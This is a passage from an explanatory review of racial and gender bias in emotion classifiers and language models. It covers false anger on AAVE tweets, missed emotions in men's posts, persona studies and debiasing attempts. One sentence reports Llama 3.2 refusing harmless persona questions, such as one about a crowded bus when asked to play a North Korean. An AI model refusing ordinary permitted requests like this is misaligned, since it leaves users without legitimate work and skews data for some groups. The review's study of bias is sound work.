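Three of the seven models in the study, a lexicon and small versions of Llama and DeepSeek, performed badly, with an average F1 of 0.20 or less. The other four were SpanEmo, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Latimer (a version of GPT-4o-mini tuned on texts from many communities), and a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions. All four wrongly predicted anger more than twice as often in dialect-heavy tweets.

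| Model | Average F1 | False positive rate for anger, all tweets | Rate for dialect-heavy tweets divided by rate for other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 0.56 | 11% | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa (GoEmotions) | 0.46 | 15% | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 0.45 | 37% | 2.3 |

SpanEmo has one of the lowest ratios but by far the largest gap, from 25% to 60%, because it predicts anger so often. GPT-4o-mini's figures imply rates of roughly 7% and 20%. A site that used SpanEmo to hold angry posts for review would also hold most calm posts in AAVE.

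The low threshold of 0.05 for SpanEmo and the RoBERTa model inflates false positives, and a higher threshold might change the gap. But the threshold can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o-mini outputs emotion labels without one and has the highest ratio.

The models had the opposite problem with joy. In dialect-heavy tweets, GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often, Latimer 3.5 times and SpanEmo 1.8 times. For GPT-4o-mini, that is roughly 16% of joyful tweets against 4%. This ratio is less certain than the one for anger because 4% of the joyful tweets in a sample this size is only a handful, so a few different labels could change the ratio a lot.

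The four models agreed more with the outsiders than with the speakers on joy, anger and disgust, but not on love. This fits the idea that models learn to read tweets the way people who don't speak AAVE do, but it doesn't show where they learned this. For one version of the task, Dorn and colleagues added explanations to the prompt, written by AAVE-speaking authors for tweets that their co-authors who don't speak AAVE had misunderstood. The explanations barely changed the models' average F1.

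### Swearing that isn't angry

"Get your lazy behind out of bed" can be an angry order or a livelier way to say "Get out of bed". Dorn and colleagues cite research on this kind of playful exaggeration in African American speech, which outsiders often take for rudeness. The reclaimed n-word and "his ass" are even more prone to this misreading. In GoEmotions, annotators likewise labelled "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger.

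To find out which dialect features affect the labels, the researchers fitted a regression for each emotion and each annotator or model, with one coefficient per feature. They then averaged the sizes of the statistically significant coefficients across emotions. For the n-word, the average was 0.17 for the speakers, 0.20 for the models and 0.29 for the outsiders. For "ass", it was 0.17 for the speakers, 0.24 for the models and 0.21 for the outsiders. The speakers' labels depended most on "done" for a completed action, as in "she done left already", with an average of 0.29.

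Models and outsiders seem to give profanity more weight than speakers do, but it is probably only one of several causes of the false predictions. The models' coefficients are only slightly higher than the speakers', and averaging only the significant coefficients makes the groups harder to compare. All the dialect features together explained 17% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's anger labels, compared with 20% for the speakers, although this model had the highest ratio of false positives.

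Profanity may also be overrepresented in the sample, because the two profane features count towards the dialect score and a tweet can qualify as dialect-heavy by containing both. A separate false positive rate for dialect-heavy tweets without profanity would show how much of the gap remains.

Research on related tasks suggests that some emotion classifiers would falsely predict anger in tweets written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all of them flagged AAVE more often than standard English. Comparing only tweets with the same keywords reduced the bias in most cases but did not remove it. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) found bias in most of the six toxicity and sentiment tools it compared,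 even after controlling for grammar, types of words and meaning.

### Predicted anger on a map

Researchers sometimes use emotion classifiers to map the mood of a city, as Dorn and colleagues did for the neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. The models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (correlation 0.27) and less in those with a larger share of White residents (−0.51). Predicted joy had a correlation of −0.10 with the share of African American residents and 0.27 with the share of White residents. These correlations are medians across models, excluding GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which processed only 2,500 tweets because of the cost.

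A correlation of 0.27 is weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods. It does not prove that the models are wrong, because nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets and people in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. The coordinates show where people tweeted, which may not be where they live.

But the error rates from the labelled sample could create such a pattern by themselves. Suppose 20% of tweets are angry in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30% of the calm tweets are dialect-heavy in the first but only 5% in the second. SpanEmo detects 91% of angry tweets, but it also labels 60% of calm dialect-heavy tweets and 25% of other calm tweets as angry. It would therefore label 47% of all tweets in the first neighbourhood as angry and 40% in the second, although the true rate is 20% in both.

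Someone who used this map to study well-being would conclude that Black neighbourhoods are unhappier. A city that used it to plan mental health services might send them to the wrong places, and a police force might read it as a warning of trouble. Collecting more tweets would not correct the error, because it does not average out.

If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

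true share = (predicted share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the first neighbourhood, the overall false positive rate is 35.5%, so the true share of angry tweets is (0.466 − 0.355)/(0.91 − 0.355) = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the second. This correction requires labels from people who understand the dialect, and separate error rates for each neighbourhood's mix of tweets, because a single rate for the whole city would leave the bias in place.

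### A model tuned on community texts

Latimer's makers tuned it on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications from around the world. Its false positive ratios were lower than GPT-4o-mini's, at 2.6 versus 2.8 for anger and 2.3 versus 2.9 for disgust. Its ratio for missed joy was also lower, at 3.5 versus 4.0.

Dorn and colleagues take this as evidence that inclusive tuning makes a model fairer. The changes all go in the right direction, but they are small, and the one for anger could easily be chance. A lower ratio also doesn't have to mean fewer mistakes. Latimer's errors for disgust were more evenly spread, but its overall false positive rate was 16%, against 15% for GPT-4o-mini. Oral histories may be too different from tweets to teach a model much about them.

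### The same message in two dialects

The tweets in the two halves of the Los Angeles sample differ in content as well as dialect. If the tweets in the half with more AAVE describe arguments more often, for instance, they may be harder to classify for that reason. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using a swap test for dialect, which compares the same message in AAVE and in standard English.

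In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both varieties and had 19 language models, including GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-5, classify each as angry or not. All 19 labeled the AAVE versions angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant for nine models.

Törnberg made the AAVE versions by applying nine features of grammar, pronunciation and word choice, such as "ain't", double negatives and "-in'" for "-ing". None of them is a swear word, so dialect can raise a model's anger ratings without added profanity. This is the best evidence that reclaimed words are not the only cause of the false predictions of anger.

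However, all 20 messages express confrontation or frustration, so the test provides little evidence of whether models find anger in cheerful posts. The messages have no correct labels, so the gap could come from a model missing real anger in the standard version. Rules can also put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would.

In a separate experiment, Törnberg found that a Black name raised ratings of aggressiveness by only about one percentage point. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and texts differ. Still, a model that passes a test with names could fail one with dialect.

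In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, again including GPT-4o-mini, rate 2,019 real AAVE tweets and crowd workers' standard English rewrites of them on 12 traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated the AAVE versions as more aggressive and ruder. Most differences were small to moderate when a model was given one tweet at a time, and they generally grew when it was given both versions together. A moderation system that ranks posts against each other may therefore be more biased than one that scores them separately.

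Telling the models which tweet was in AAVE did not help, and in side-by-side comparisons it increased the differences for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits, such as incoherence, but widened it for aggression and rudeness when the model rated tweets one at a time.

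The largest of these tests concerns sentiment. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a language model to translate 17,479 AAVE tweets into standard English and then back into AAVE. If a classifier gives both AAVE versions the same label but the standard English version a different one, the dialect is a more likely cause than a bad translation. Among tweets whose two AAVE versions got the same label, four of six language models labeled the standard English version differently for 13% to 21%. The other two did so for 42% and 48%, but they were erratic in general and often gave different labels to the two AAVE versions.

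These percentages include changes in both directions. The same study also ran an ordinary RoBERTa sentiment classifier on every tweet, which labelled 19% of the AAVE tweets and 25% of the standard versions as positive. When the two versions got different labels, the standard version's was more positive about two-thirds of the time. This resembles the failure to detect joy in the Los Angeles tweets, although the translator may have made some of the tweets more polite.

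The study's remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal numbers while it processes a text. The researchers calculate the average difference between those numbers for AAVE and for standard English, then add a multiple of that difference to the numbers in four of the model's layers. In Phi-4, this reduced the share of tweets whose sentiment label depended on the dialect from 26% to 14%. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, the share fell from 49% to 35%, which would still be far too high for a moderation system.

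The 2026 tests make it unlikely that the Los Angeles result comes only from the choice of tweets or from GPT-4o-mini's small size. But both sets of real tweets come from the corpus published in 2016, and slang has changed since then. Nobody seems to have used recent posts and a current model to repeat the central measurement, the rate of false predictions of anger judged against speakers' own labels.

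## TalkLife: men's emotions missed more often than women's

On TalkLife, a social media platform where people share their feelings and support each other, writers attach a mood to each post themselves. The African American annotators who labelled the Los Angeles tweets knew the dialect but still had to guess what the writers felt. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (January 2026), Smirnov and colleagues tested 18 classifiers against the TalkLife writers' own labels and found more mistakes on posts by men than on posts by women. This gap is between groups of writers, whatever they write about, unlike the KOTE model's higher contempt scores for comments with female words.

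### Posts labelled by their writers

Kushner and Sharma (2020) explain in *Bursts of Activity* that TalkLife users must choose a mood, such as "lonely" or "hopeful", for every new post. Some posts are detailed questions, while others are remarks like "The leaves are crunchy today". A reader could hardly guess the writer's mood from that remark, but the tag records it.

Smirnov and colleagues obtained 6.6 million posts written between August 2011 and January 2019. They used 16 of the 64 moods and grouped them into sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness, so "annoyed" and "furious" both count as anger. They left out very short and very long posts. They also left out posts by users who had not given their gender as male or female, because other genders had too few posts for statistical analysis. This left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users.

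Readers' labels can differ greatly from writers' own. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, had people read 2,640 posts from Vent, another app where writers tag their own emotions. On average, readers chose the writer's exact emotion from 88 options 11% of the time, and the right one of nine broad categories 34% of the time.

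### Two kinds of error and two hypotheses

The classifiers use different labels, so Smirnov and colleagues converted every prediction to positive, negative or neutral. A valence error is a positive label on a post with a negative mood, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label on a post with a positive or negative mood.

The valence and salience error rates each leave out the other kind of mistake. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 sad posts as negative, 15 as positive and 25 as neutral. Its valence error is 15/(15 + 60) = 20%, its salience error is 25/(25 + 60) = 29%, and its total error is 40%. These measures are lenient because they don't count mistaking anger for sadness as an error.

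There were reasons to expect classifiers to do worse on either women's or men's posts. Women appear less often than men in many training datasets, and annotators may hold stereotypes about how women write, so classifiers might be less accurate on women's posts. But psychologists have found that women express emotions more openly, especially positive ones, and that men report more difficulty describing their feelings, which could make men's posts harder to classify. Smirnov and colleagues preregistered their study, recording the design in advance, including the thresholds for statistical significance.

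### Higher error rates for men

The preregistered tests covered nine classifiers: six fine-tuned language models and three lexicon methods, including VADER. The table shows how often the valence error was significantly higher for one gender.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Higher for men | Higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative moods | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
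| Sixteen moods | 144 | 115 | 0 |

The gap was wider for salience error, so the classifiers were particularly likely to find no emotion in men's posts. LEIA and SiEBERT, two of the language models, cannot make this error because they have no neutral label. The NRC lexicon seemed to miss negative moods more often in women's posts, but that difference did not meet the preregistered threshold.

Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine large language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. All nine had higher error rates for men on both measures. The researchers did not preregister these tests, so they call them exploratory.

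The results are very consistent, but the comparisons are not independent because all the models classified the same posts. The significance tests also treat each post as separate evidence, although the average user wrote about 12 posts. With so many texts, as in the KOTE masking test, even a gap of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant.

### Human readers make more mistakes with men too

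These different methods might share a bias because they all depend on people's judgments of emotion, so Smirnov and colleagues checked whether human readers are also worse at recognizing men's emotions. They used enISEAR, a corpus that Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) introduced in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*. People in the UK and Ireland had described an event that made them feel one of seven emotions. Five other people then read each description without the emotion word and guessed the emotion.

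The readers' labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Using the majority label for each text gives error rates of 23.4% and 18.2%. The second comparison is more cautious because it counts each text once, and the difference is only just significant (p = 0.047).

The mix of emotions does not explain the gap, because the two that readers had the most trouble with, shame and disgust, made up a slightly larger share of the women's descriptions than of the men's. But the texts are commissioned accounts of single events, not online comments, and confusing shame with guilt counts as an error here but would not in the TalkLife analysis.

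If annotators misread men more often, a model trained on their labels can learn the same mistakes. That cannot fully explain the gap, because LEIA also has it, and Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues (2023) trained LEIA on more than 6 million Vent posts labeled by the writers themselves. The researchers don't know the writers' gender, so LEIA may have learned mostly from women.

In an older experiment, reported in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) trained models to predict British TripAdvisor users' ratings of hotels and restaurants from the text of their reviews. Some models learned only from men's reviews, some only from women's and some from both. Thelwall inferred each reviewer's gender from their first name.

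The models predicted women's ratings better in almost every comparison. For three-star hotels, with 4,000 training reviews, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.78 for women's reviews and between 0.745 and 0.76 for men's. Training only on men's reviews often improved predictions for men slightly, but did not close the gap. Neither outside annotators nor a shortage of men's texts can explain this result, which suggests that men's and women's reviews themselves differ.

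### The bias attribution factor

The gap can mislead anyone who uses a classifier to compare how often groups express an emotion. Suppose 20% of women's posts and 20% of men's posts are sad, and a classifier misses 30% of the sad posts by women and 35% of those by men. It finds sadness in 14% of women's posts and 13% of men's. Women then appear to express sadness 7.7% more often than men, although the true rates are equal.

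Smirnov and colleagues call this false difference the bias attribution factor. If f is the true share of posts with the emotion, e the error rate for women and d the extra error for men, the classifier detects f(1 − e) for women and f(1 − e − d) for men. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 gives the relative difference, and f cancels out:

bias attribution factor = (1 − e)/(1 − e − d) − 1 = 0.70/0.65 − 1 = 0.077

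The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood, with a maximum of 50%. Averaged across models, it was highest for "excited" (23.7%), "furious" (16.6%) and "lonely" (15.5%), and lowest for "angry" (5.3%), "frustrated" (4.1%) and "annoyed" (3.8%). Men's anger was therefore not always hard to detect, and the classifiers detected annoyance almost as well in men as in women.

A high factor can come from a small gap in error rates. If the classifier missed 70% of women's sad posts and 75% of men's, the gap would be 5 percentage points, but the factor would be 0.30/0.25 − 1 = 20%. The factor is therefore largest for emotions that a classifier often misses in both men and women.

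The formula also leaves out false positives. In the first example, suppose the classifier labels 10% of non-sad posts as sad, for both genders. It then labels 22% of women's posts and 21% of men's as sad, and the false difference shrinks from 7.7% to 4.8%.

The full factor applies when one group consists only of women and the other only of men. Smirnov and colleagues warn that the bias could also distort studies of how emotions change over time if the share of men among posters changes. They compare the bias with earlier findings that anxiety rose by 20% on social media after the election of a prime minister in Spain, and that sadness rose by 40% in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

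But the mix of men and women posting would have to change drastically to produce increases like these. If the share of women rose from 40% to 60%, a gap of 7.7% would create a false increase of only 1.5%, and even a gap of 50% would create one of about 8%. The gap is a serious problem for direct comparisons between men and women, but a smaller one for studies of sudden changes in the public mood.

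A researcher who knows the writers' genders can measure the classifier's accuracy separately for each gender, as Thelwall suggests, and then apply the same correction as for the Los Angeles neighbourhoods. Here the error rates must come from similar texts that the writers have labelled themselves, because other readers may miss the same emotions as the classifier.

### Emotions that are not in the text

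Men may put less of what they feel into words. If a man writes "going for a coffee" and tags the post as sad, no reader could tell from the text that he was sad, and it seems odd to call a classifier biased for missing it.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) offer a way to think about this in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

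gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

N is noise, the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. B is statistical bias, the error from using a type of model that suits a group badly. V is variance, the error that comes from the particular training sample. Variance can be larger for a group with few examples.

Better models and more training data can reduce B and V, but not N. Suppose half of the posts by each gender are positive and half are negative, and that 30% of men's posts and 20% of women's give no clue to the writer's mood. Even a classifier that gets every other post right has to guess on these and will be wrong about half the time, so its error rate will be about 15% for men and 10% for women. It could equalise the two rates only by making more mistakes on women's posts or by using information from outside the post, such as what the person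 wrote the day before.

Some gaps are of a different kind. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from the text of book reviews and made larger errors for books by women. They estimate that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove the gap completely.

There is some evidence that noise contributes to the gap on TalkLife. Thelwall concludes from the hotel and restaurant reviews that sentiment is "intrinsically easier to detect" in women's texts. However, those models relied on single words and short phrases, so a better model might have detected more of the sentiment in the men's reviews. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that a model trained only on Vent writers' labels agreed better with readers (F1 of 0.47) than with the writers (0.40). This fits the idea that neither people nor models can detect some of what writers feel, but the study did not compare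 men with women.

TalkLife's design may also widen the gap between men and women. Aroyehun and colleagues point out that on Vent, where other users can see the tag, a writer can express the emotion through the tag and use the text for something else. Writers could do the same on TalkLife, and if men do so more often than women, the gap would be larger there than on a site without mood tags. Some tags may also be careless or ironic, and nobody can check them against what the writer felt.

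Whether missing an emotion that can't be inferred from a post counts as bias depends on whether "bias" refers to the cause of the error or its effects. The TalkLife results do not show that a classifier would treat the same words differently if a man had written them. None of the classifiers received the writer's gender, so the gap in error rates must come from differences in the posts and their tags. Whatever its cause, the gap would still lead a support service looking for distress to miss more men, and a researcher to underestimate how often men are sad.

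The remedy depends on the cause. Training on more posts by men could help if the models misclassify the ways men express emotion. If the emotion is missing from the text, the service would have to ask people how they feel or let them choose a mood tag.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could have several people read a sample of TalkLife posts and keep only those where most readers recognise the writer's mood. If classifiers still made more mistakes on men's posts, they would be missing emotions that people can see. Comparing how often readers failed to recognise men's and women's moods in the full sample would give a rough idea of how much is missing from the text, though readers can also misunderstand men.

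Larger language models might pick up subtler hints. Smirnov and colleagues did not test them, because they ran every model on their own computers to protect users' privacy. Li and colleagues did test some larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against writers' own labels, but their study was too small to analyze each demographic group reliably. It is still unclear whether the gap shrinks in larger models.

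## Large language models as emotion classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from texts that people had labelled for emotion. A general language model such as GPT-4o doesn't need a labelled corpus. A developer can give it a comment and a list of emotions and ask which of them the writer expresses.

Large language models can identify writers' emotions better than human annotators can. The study by Li and colleagues compared both with the writers' own labels. Five language models had a recall of 0.50, while annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race had a recall of 0.29. Precision was 0.38 for both, so the models found more of the writers' emotions, but the emotions they identified were no more likely to be correct.

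To answer, a language model calculates a number z for every word it could write next and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(word) = e^z(word) / Σ e^z

Suppose that for the bus comment only three words matter, with z at 2.0 for "surprise", 1.3 for "gratitude" and 0.2 for "anger". The probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the word "Muslim" adds 0.5 to z for "anger", they become 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, an association with anger also makes the model less likely to answer "gratitude". In a fine-tuned GoEmotions classifier, where every label has its own sigmoid, a higher score for anger does not by itself lower the others.

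When a large language model classifies emotions without annotators for the task, a few annotators' misreadings of slang or dislike of a politician can't pass directly into the classifier. The model still has associations from web text and from later training on sample answers and people's ratings of its answers, and these are harder to trace. Plisiecki and colleagues could delete 459 posts and retrain their Polish model, but an OpenAI customer can't find the texts that led GPT-4o to associate a group with an emotion.

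Prompted models make biased errors on real posts, as GPT-4o-mini did with tweets in AAVE and nine language models did with men's posts on TalkLife. But most research on their emotion stereotypes gives them a different task. Given the sentence "My manager gave my promotion to someone else," a comment classifier has to identify what the writer feels. In most stereotype studies, researchers instead ask the model what, for example, a Black woman would feel in that situation, or what the model would feel if it were a Black woman.

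### Answers in the role of someone else

In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had language models play a man or a woman and name the emotion they would feel in a given situation. For the same event, the models tended to name anger when playing a man and sadness when playing a woman.

In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models attribute different emotions to people of different nationalities. They told four models, including GPT-4o-mini, to answer as a person from one of 110 countries, then asked for the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,665 events. For "a big fight with my parents", Gemma 2 answered anger as an American and sadness as a Zambian. Overall, the models named shame more often for countries in Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often for African countries.

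The events come from a survey in which people recalled a time they felt a particular emotion, so Kamruzzaman and colleagues could compare the models' answers with those of real respondents from 16 countries. The models recognised at least 85% of the joyful events in every country. For shame, the share ranged from 20% for the United States and Australia to 65% for Malawi. The higher share for Malawi doesn't show that the models are better at judging Malawians' emotions, because a model that answers "shame" more often in the role of a Malawian will also recognise more of the shameful events.

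Llama 3.2 refused to answer in 6.0% of cases for Asia-Pacific countries and 3.3% to 3.8% for other regions. When asked to answer as a North Korean, it refused even for "Getting into a crowded bus". If a classifier refused like this on real comments, more data would be missing for some groups than for others.

In a more elaborate experiment, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, assigned one identity to the model and another to the person in the event. For example, a model in the role of a White person rated from 0 to 100 how sad a Black person felt after dozens of job rejections. They used 6,050 events and four open models, and averaged the ratings for each pair of identities. Their measure of the gap is

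δ = (mean for same-group pairs − mean for different-group pairs) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the averages across all pairs. For race, the smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, had a δ of 1.73. Its σ was 15.4 points, so it rated emotions about 27 points higher when the two people belonged to the same group. That is a very large gap, but it nearly vanished in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where δ was 0.66 for race, 0.33 for nationality and −0.19 for religion.

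The wording also mattered more than δ shows. When Hou and colleagues retold the events in the third person, the small model's δ for race barely changed, at 1.62, but σ fell to 7.8 points. The gap in actual ratings therefore halved, to about 13 points.

A comment classifier normally has no race or religion, so it has no in-group to favour. But a developer could introduce in-group bias by telling a model to judge comments as a Christian or an American would.

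### "Frustration" for 26.5% of emotions

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B misclassified 26.5% of all emotions as frustration when speaking as a physically disabled person. The model had to name the emotion in scenarios that GPT-4o wrote, 20 for each of 135 emotion words, and these were not texts by disabled people or about them.

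Only 20 of the 2,700 scenarios, or 0.7%, were written to convey frustration, so 26.5% is far too many. Some of the excess probably has nothing to do with disability. Even without a persona, Llama chose the exact word only 15.2% of the time, and a model that must pick from 135 words may often choose a common one. The fair baseline is how often it answers "frustration" without a persona. When Okawa and colleagues sorted the 135 words into six broad emotions, accuracy without a persona rose to 87.1%, so many of the wrong words belonged to the same broad emotion as the right one.

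Llama also often labelled other negative emotions as shame when it spoke as an Asian person and as guilt when it spoke as a Hindu. In the role of a low-income Black man, it often mislabelled sadness as anger. Of the scenarios it labelled as anger in that role, 76.2% were about anger, compared with 80.7% in the role of a low-income White man.

The researchers also gave 60 people one scenario for each emotion word and asked them to choose among six emotions. Black participants, like Llama's Black personas, were more likely than others to see anger in frightening scenarios. Women and female personas more often saw fear in scenarios meant to convey anger. Both tendencies were stronger in the participants than in the model.

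So a persona can be roughly right about a group's average answers and still misrepresent many of its members. With only 16 Black participants, the match is suggestive at best. The comparison covers gender, race and education but not disability, so it doesn't show whether disabled people would choose "frustration" nearly as often as Llama did.

### Race in words and in photographs

Asking a model how someone else feels is closer to classifying a comment than asking it to play a role. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) asked four models that process text and images what a person would mainly feel in each of 2,100 events. The question either named the person's race and gender, as in "a Black male", or included a photograph of a face with a neutral expression.

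When the question named the person's race, the models answered "anger" 39% more often for Black people (about 34,300 times) than for Asian people (24,600). They answered "shame" most often for Asian people. The differences were much smaller with photographs alone, although the models could identify the person's race in 77% of the pictures. Written labels therefore had more effect than faces, which is a concern for comment classifiers because comments mention groups in words.

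The significance tests make these results look more certain than they are. The researchers asked the models each written question 50 times to match the 400 photographs, but the same answer given 50 times does not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The questions may also exaggerate the effect. A comment about a late bus would include many details besides the driver's race, but each question contains little besides an event and a race, so a model may respond as if the race is supposed to matter.

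### A thousand captions with the gender swapped

In a 1976 experiment, people who watched the same infant reactions tended to describe them as anger if they thought the child was a boy and as fear if they thought it was a girl. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, November 2025) recalls this experiment and examines whether language models do something similar with written descriptions.

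The researchers took 1,000 captions that software had generated from photographs. Each caption describes who the person is, what they are doing and where. They made one version about a man, one about a woman and one without gender, which used words like "adult" and "this person". They then asked six models to choose the person's most likely emotions from a list of 26.

For each emotion, they compared its share of all the labels for women with its share of all the labels for men, using a chi-square test:

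χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts are those that would occur if gender made no difference. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Labels for women | Labels for men | Difference | Emotions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4,737 | 4,734 | 0.1% | doubt/confusion |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,610 | 4,553 | 1.3% | none |
| DeepSeek | 3,820 | 3,759 | 1.6% | none |
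| Llama 3.3 70B | 5,869 | 5,843 | 0.4% | anticipation, sensitivity |
| Mistral 7B | 3,008 | 2,920 | 3.0% | pleasure |
| TinyLlama | 12,356 | 12,531 | −1.4% | none |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased on at least one emotion, but only three of the six are, and even that count overstates the evidence. Each model had 26 tests, except DeepSeek, which had 25 because it never predicted sensitivity. Only four of the 155 tests were significant, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. A completely unbiased model given 26 tests would still show at least one "bias" about 74% of the time.

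The four results also do not resemble the stereotype from 2024. No model differed significantly on anger or sadness. For GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the study, χ² was 0.00 for both emotions.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models ignore gender, because the chi-square test is weak here. It treats the captions about men and women as unrelated, when they are the same 1,000 captions with only the gender changed. Suppose a model assigns sadness to 200 of the captions about men. When the captions describe women instead, it adds sadness to 50 and drops it from 20, for a total of 230. A test that compares the captions pair by pair would give a p-value below 0.001. The chi-square test, with about 4,600 labels per gender, would give a p-value of about 0.15, which is not significant.

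Any consistent gender difference on these captions is probably small. That fits the results from 2018, when gender tended to affect scores most in sentences with few other clues to emotion. A caption describes a scene in some detail, while the questions about race gave only an event, and many comments are shorter than either.

### Three prompts and one round of training

Herbert and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the gender difference in Mistral 7B, whose total number of labels differed most between women and men. They added the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have." to one prompt. They included two examples in another, a woman and a man who each wipe their eyes and smile at a photograph, both labeled with the same six emotions. In a third, they told the model to explain its reasoning before answering. They also fine-tuned the model.

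| Method | Labels per caption about a woman | Extra labels for women | Emotions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.0 | 3.0% | 1 |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 3.2 | 2.3% | 1 |
| Two examples | 5.2 | 1.9% | 5 |
| Reasoning first | 8.7 | 2.6% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.7 | 0.5% | 0 |

The two examples were supposed to show that gender doesn't matter, yet the number of significant differences rose from one to five. If the emotions were independent, an unbiased model would reach five only about 1% of the time, so this is the study's clearest sign that gender affects the answers. Two of the five emotions, happiness and sensitivity, appear in the examples, and Mistral may have copied them more often for one gender. The longer answers also gave the test more labels, which makes small differences easier to detect.

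A prompt does not change the model's internal numbers, or weights, so the word "woman" still activates whatever the model associates with women. An instruction to disregard bias also does not identify which answers are biased. To detect the bias, the model would have to determine what it would have output about a man.

For fine-tuning, the researchers took 100 other human-labeled captions, wrote a male and a female version of each, and gave both versions the same labels. They included each version ten times with the labels in random order, for a total of 2,000 training examples. As with the swapped comments in KOTE, the gender word no longer helps to predict the labels.

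They used a method called LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. This makes it practical to fine-tune a large model on a small budget, but only if its weights are available. Customers of a closed model can use only the fine-tuning its owner offers.

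The explanation of why training should work better is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Mistral had only one significant difference to begin with, and an unbiased model would have none about a quarter of the time. The drop in extra labels from 3.0% to 0.5% is more encouraging, though 3.0% was already a small gap.

A classifier can also treat everyone equally by giving everyone the same answer. In the workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral with somewhat different settings and again found no significant differences. But this model assigned about 21 of the 26 emotions to each caption and never predicted anger, so it is useless to a moderator even though it treats women and men equally. The fine-tuned model in the November 2025 version assigned a more plausible six labels per caption, but the researchers did not check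 in either version whether the labels were right.

Another of their experiments shows how much a small training set can change a model. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 gender-neutral captions. The copy trained on captions about women predicted suffering 79 times, and the copy trained on captions about men predicted it 20 times. For disquietment, a kind of unease, the counts were 76 and 188. The two copies differed significantly on 14 of the 26 emotions.

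The two sets of captions came from different photographs, so these numbers may not show what the model learned about women and men. A few pictures of injured women could account for much of the difference in suffering. Training two copies of the model on two random sets of captions about women would show how much the outputs vary for reasons unrelated to gender. As Herbert and colleagues suggest, a small training set may need to be balanced by emotion as well as gender.

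### Does it help to know who wrote the text?

Information about a comment's writer might help when the comment is ambiguous. Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) tested this in *Less Is More?* with 500 annotators and 250 texts. One group saw each text with demographic information about its author, and the other saw only the text. The annotators had the same task as a comment classifier, so the results apply to such classifiers more directly than those of the persona studies do.

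The information did not make annotators agree more with each other or with the correct label, except on texts where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative. "The test says I'm pregnant" could be such a text, since it may mean something different from a 16-year-old than from a 34-year-old. BamNLP's *Papers and Workshops at LREC 2026*, a summary by the researchers' own group, says that the information "can even harm" agreement.

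Weber and colleagues also found that annotators were better at identifying the correct emotion when it matched a gender stereotype. Language models given the same task without examples showed similar results.

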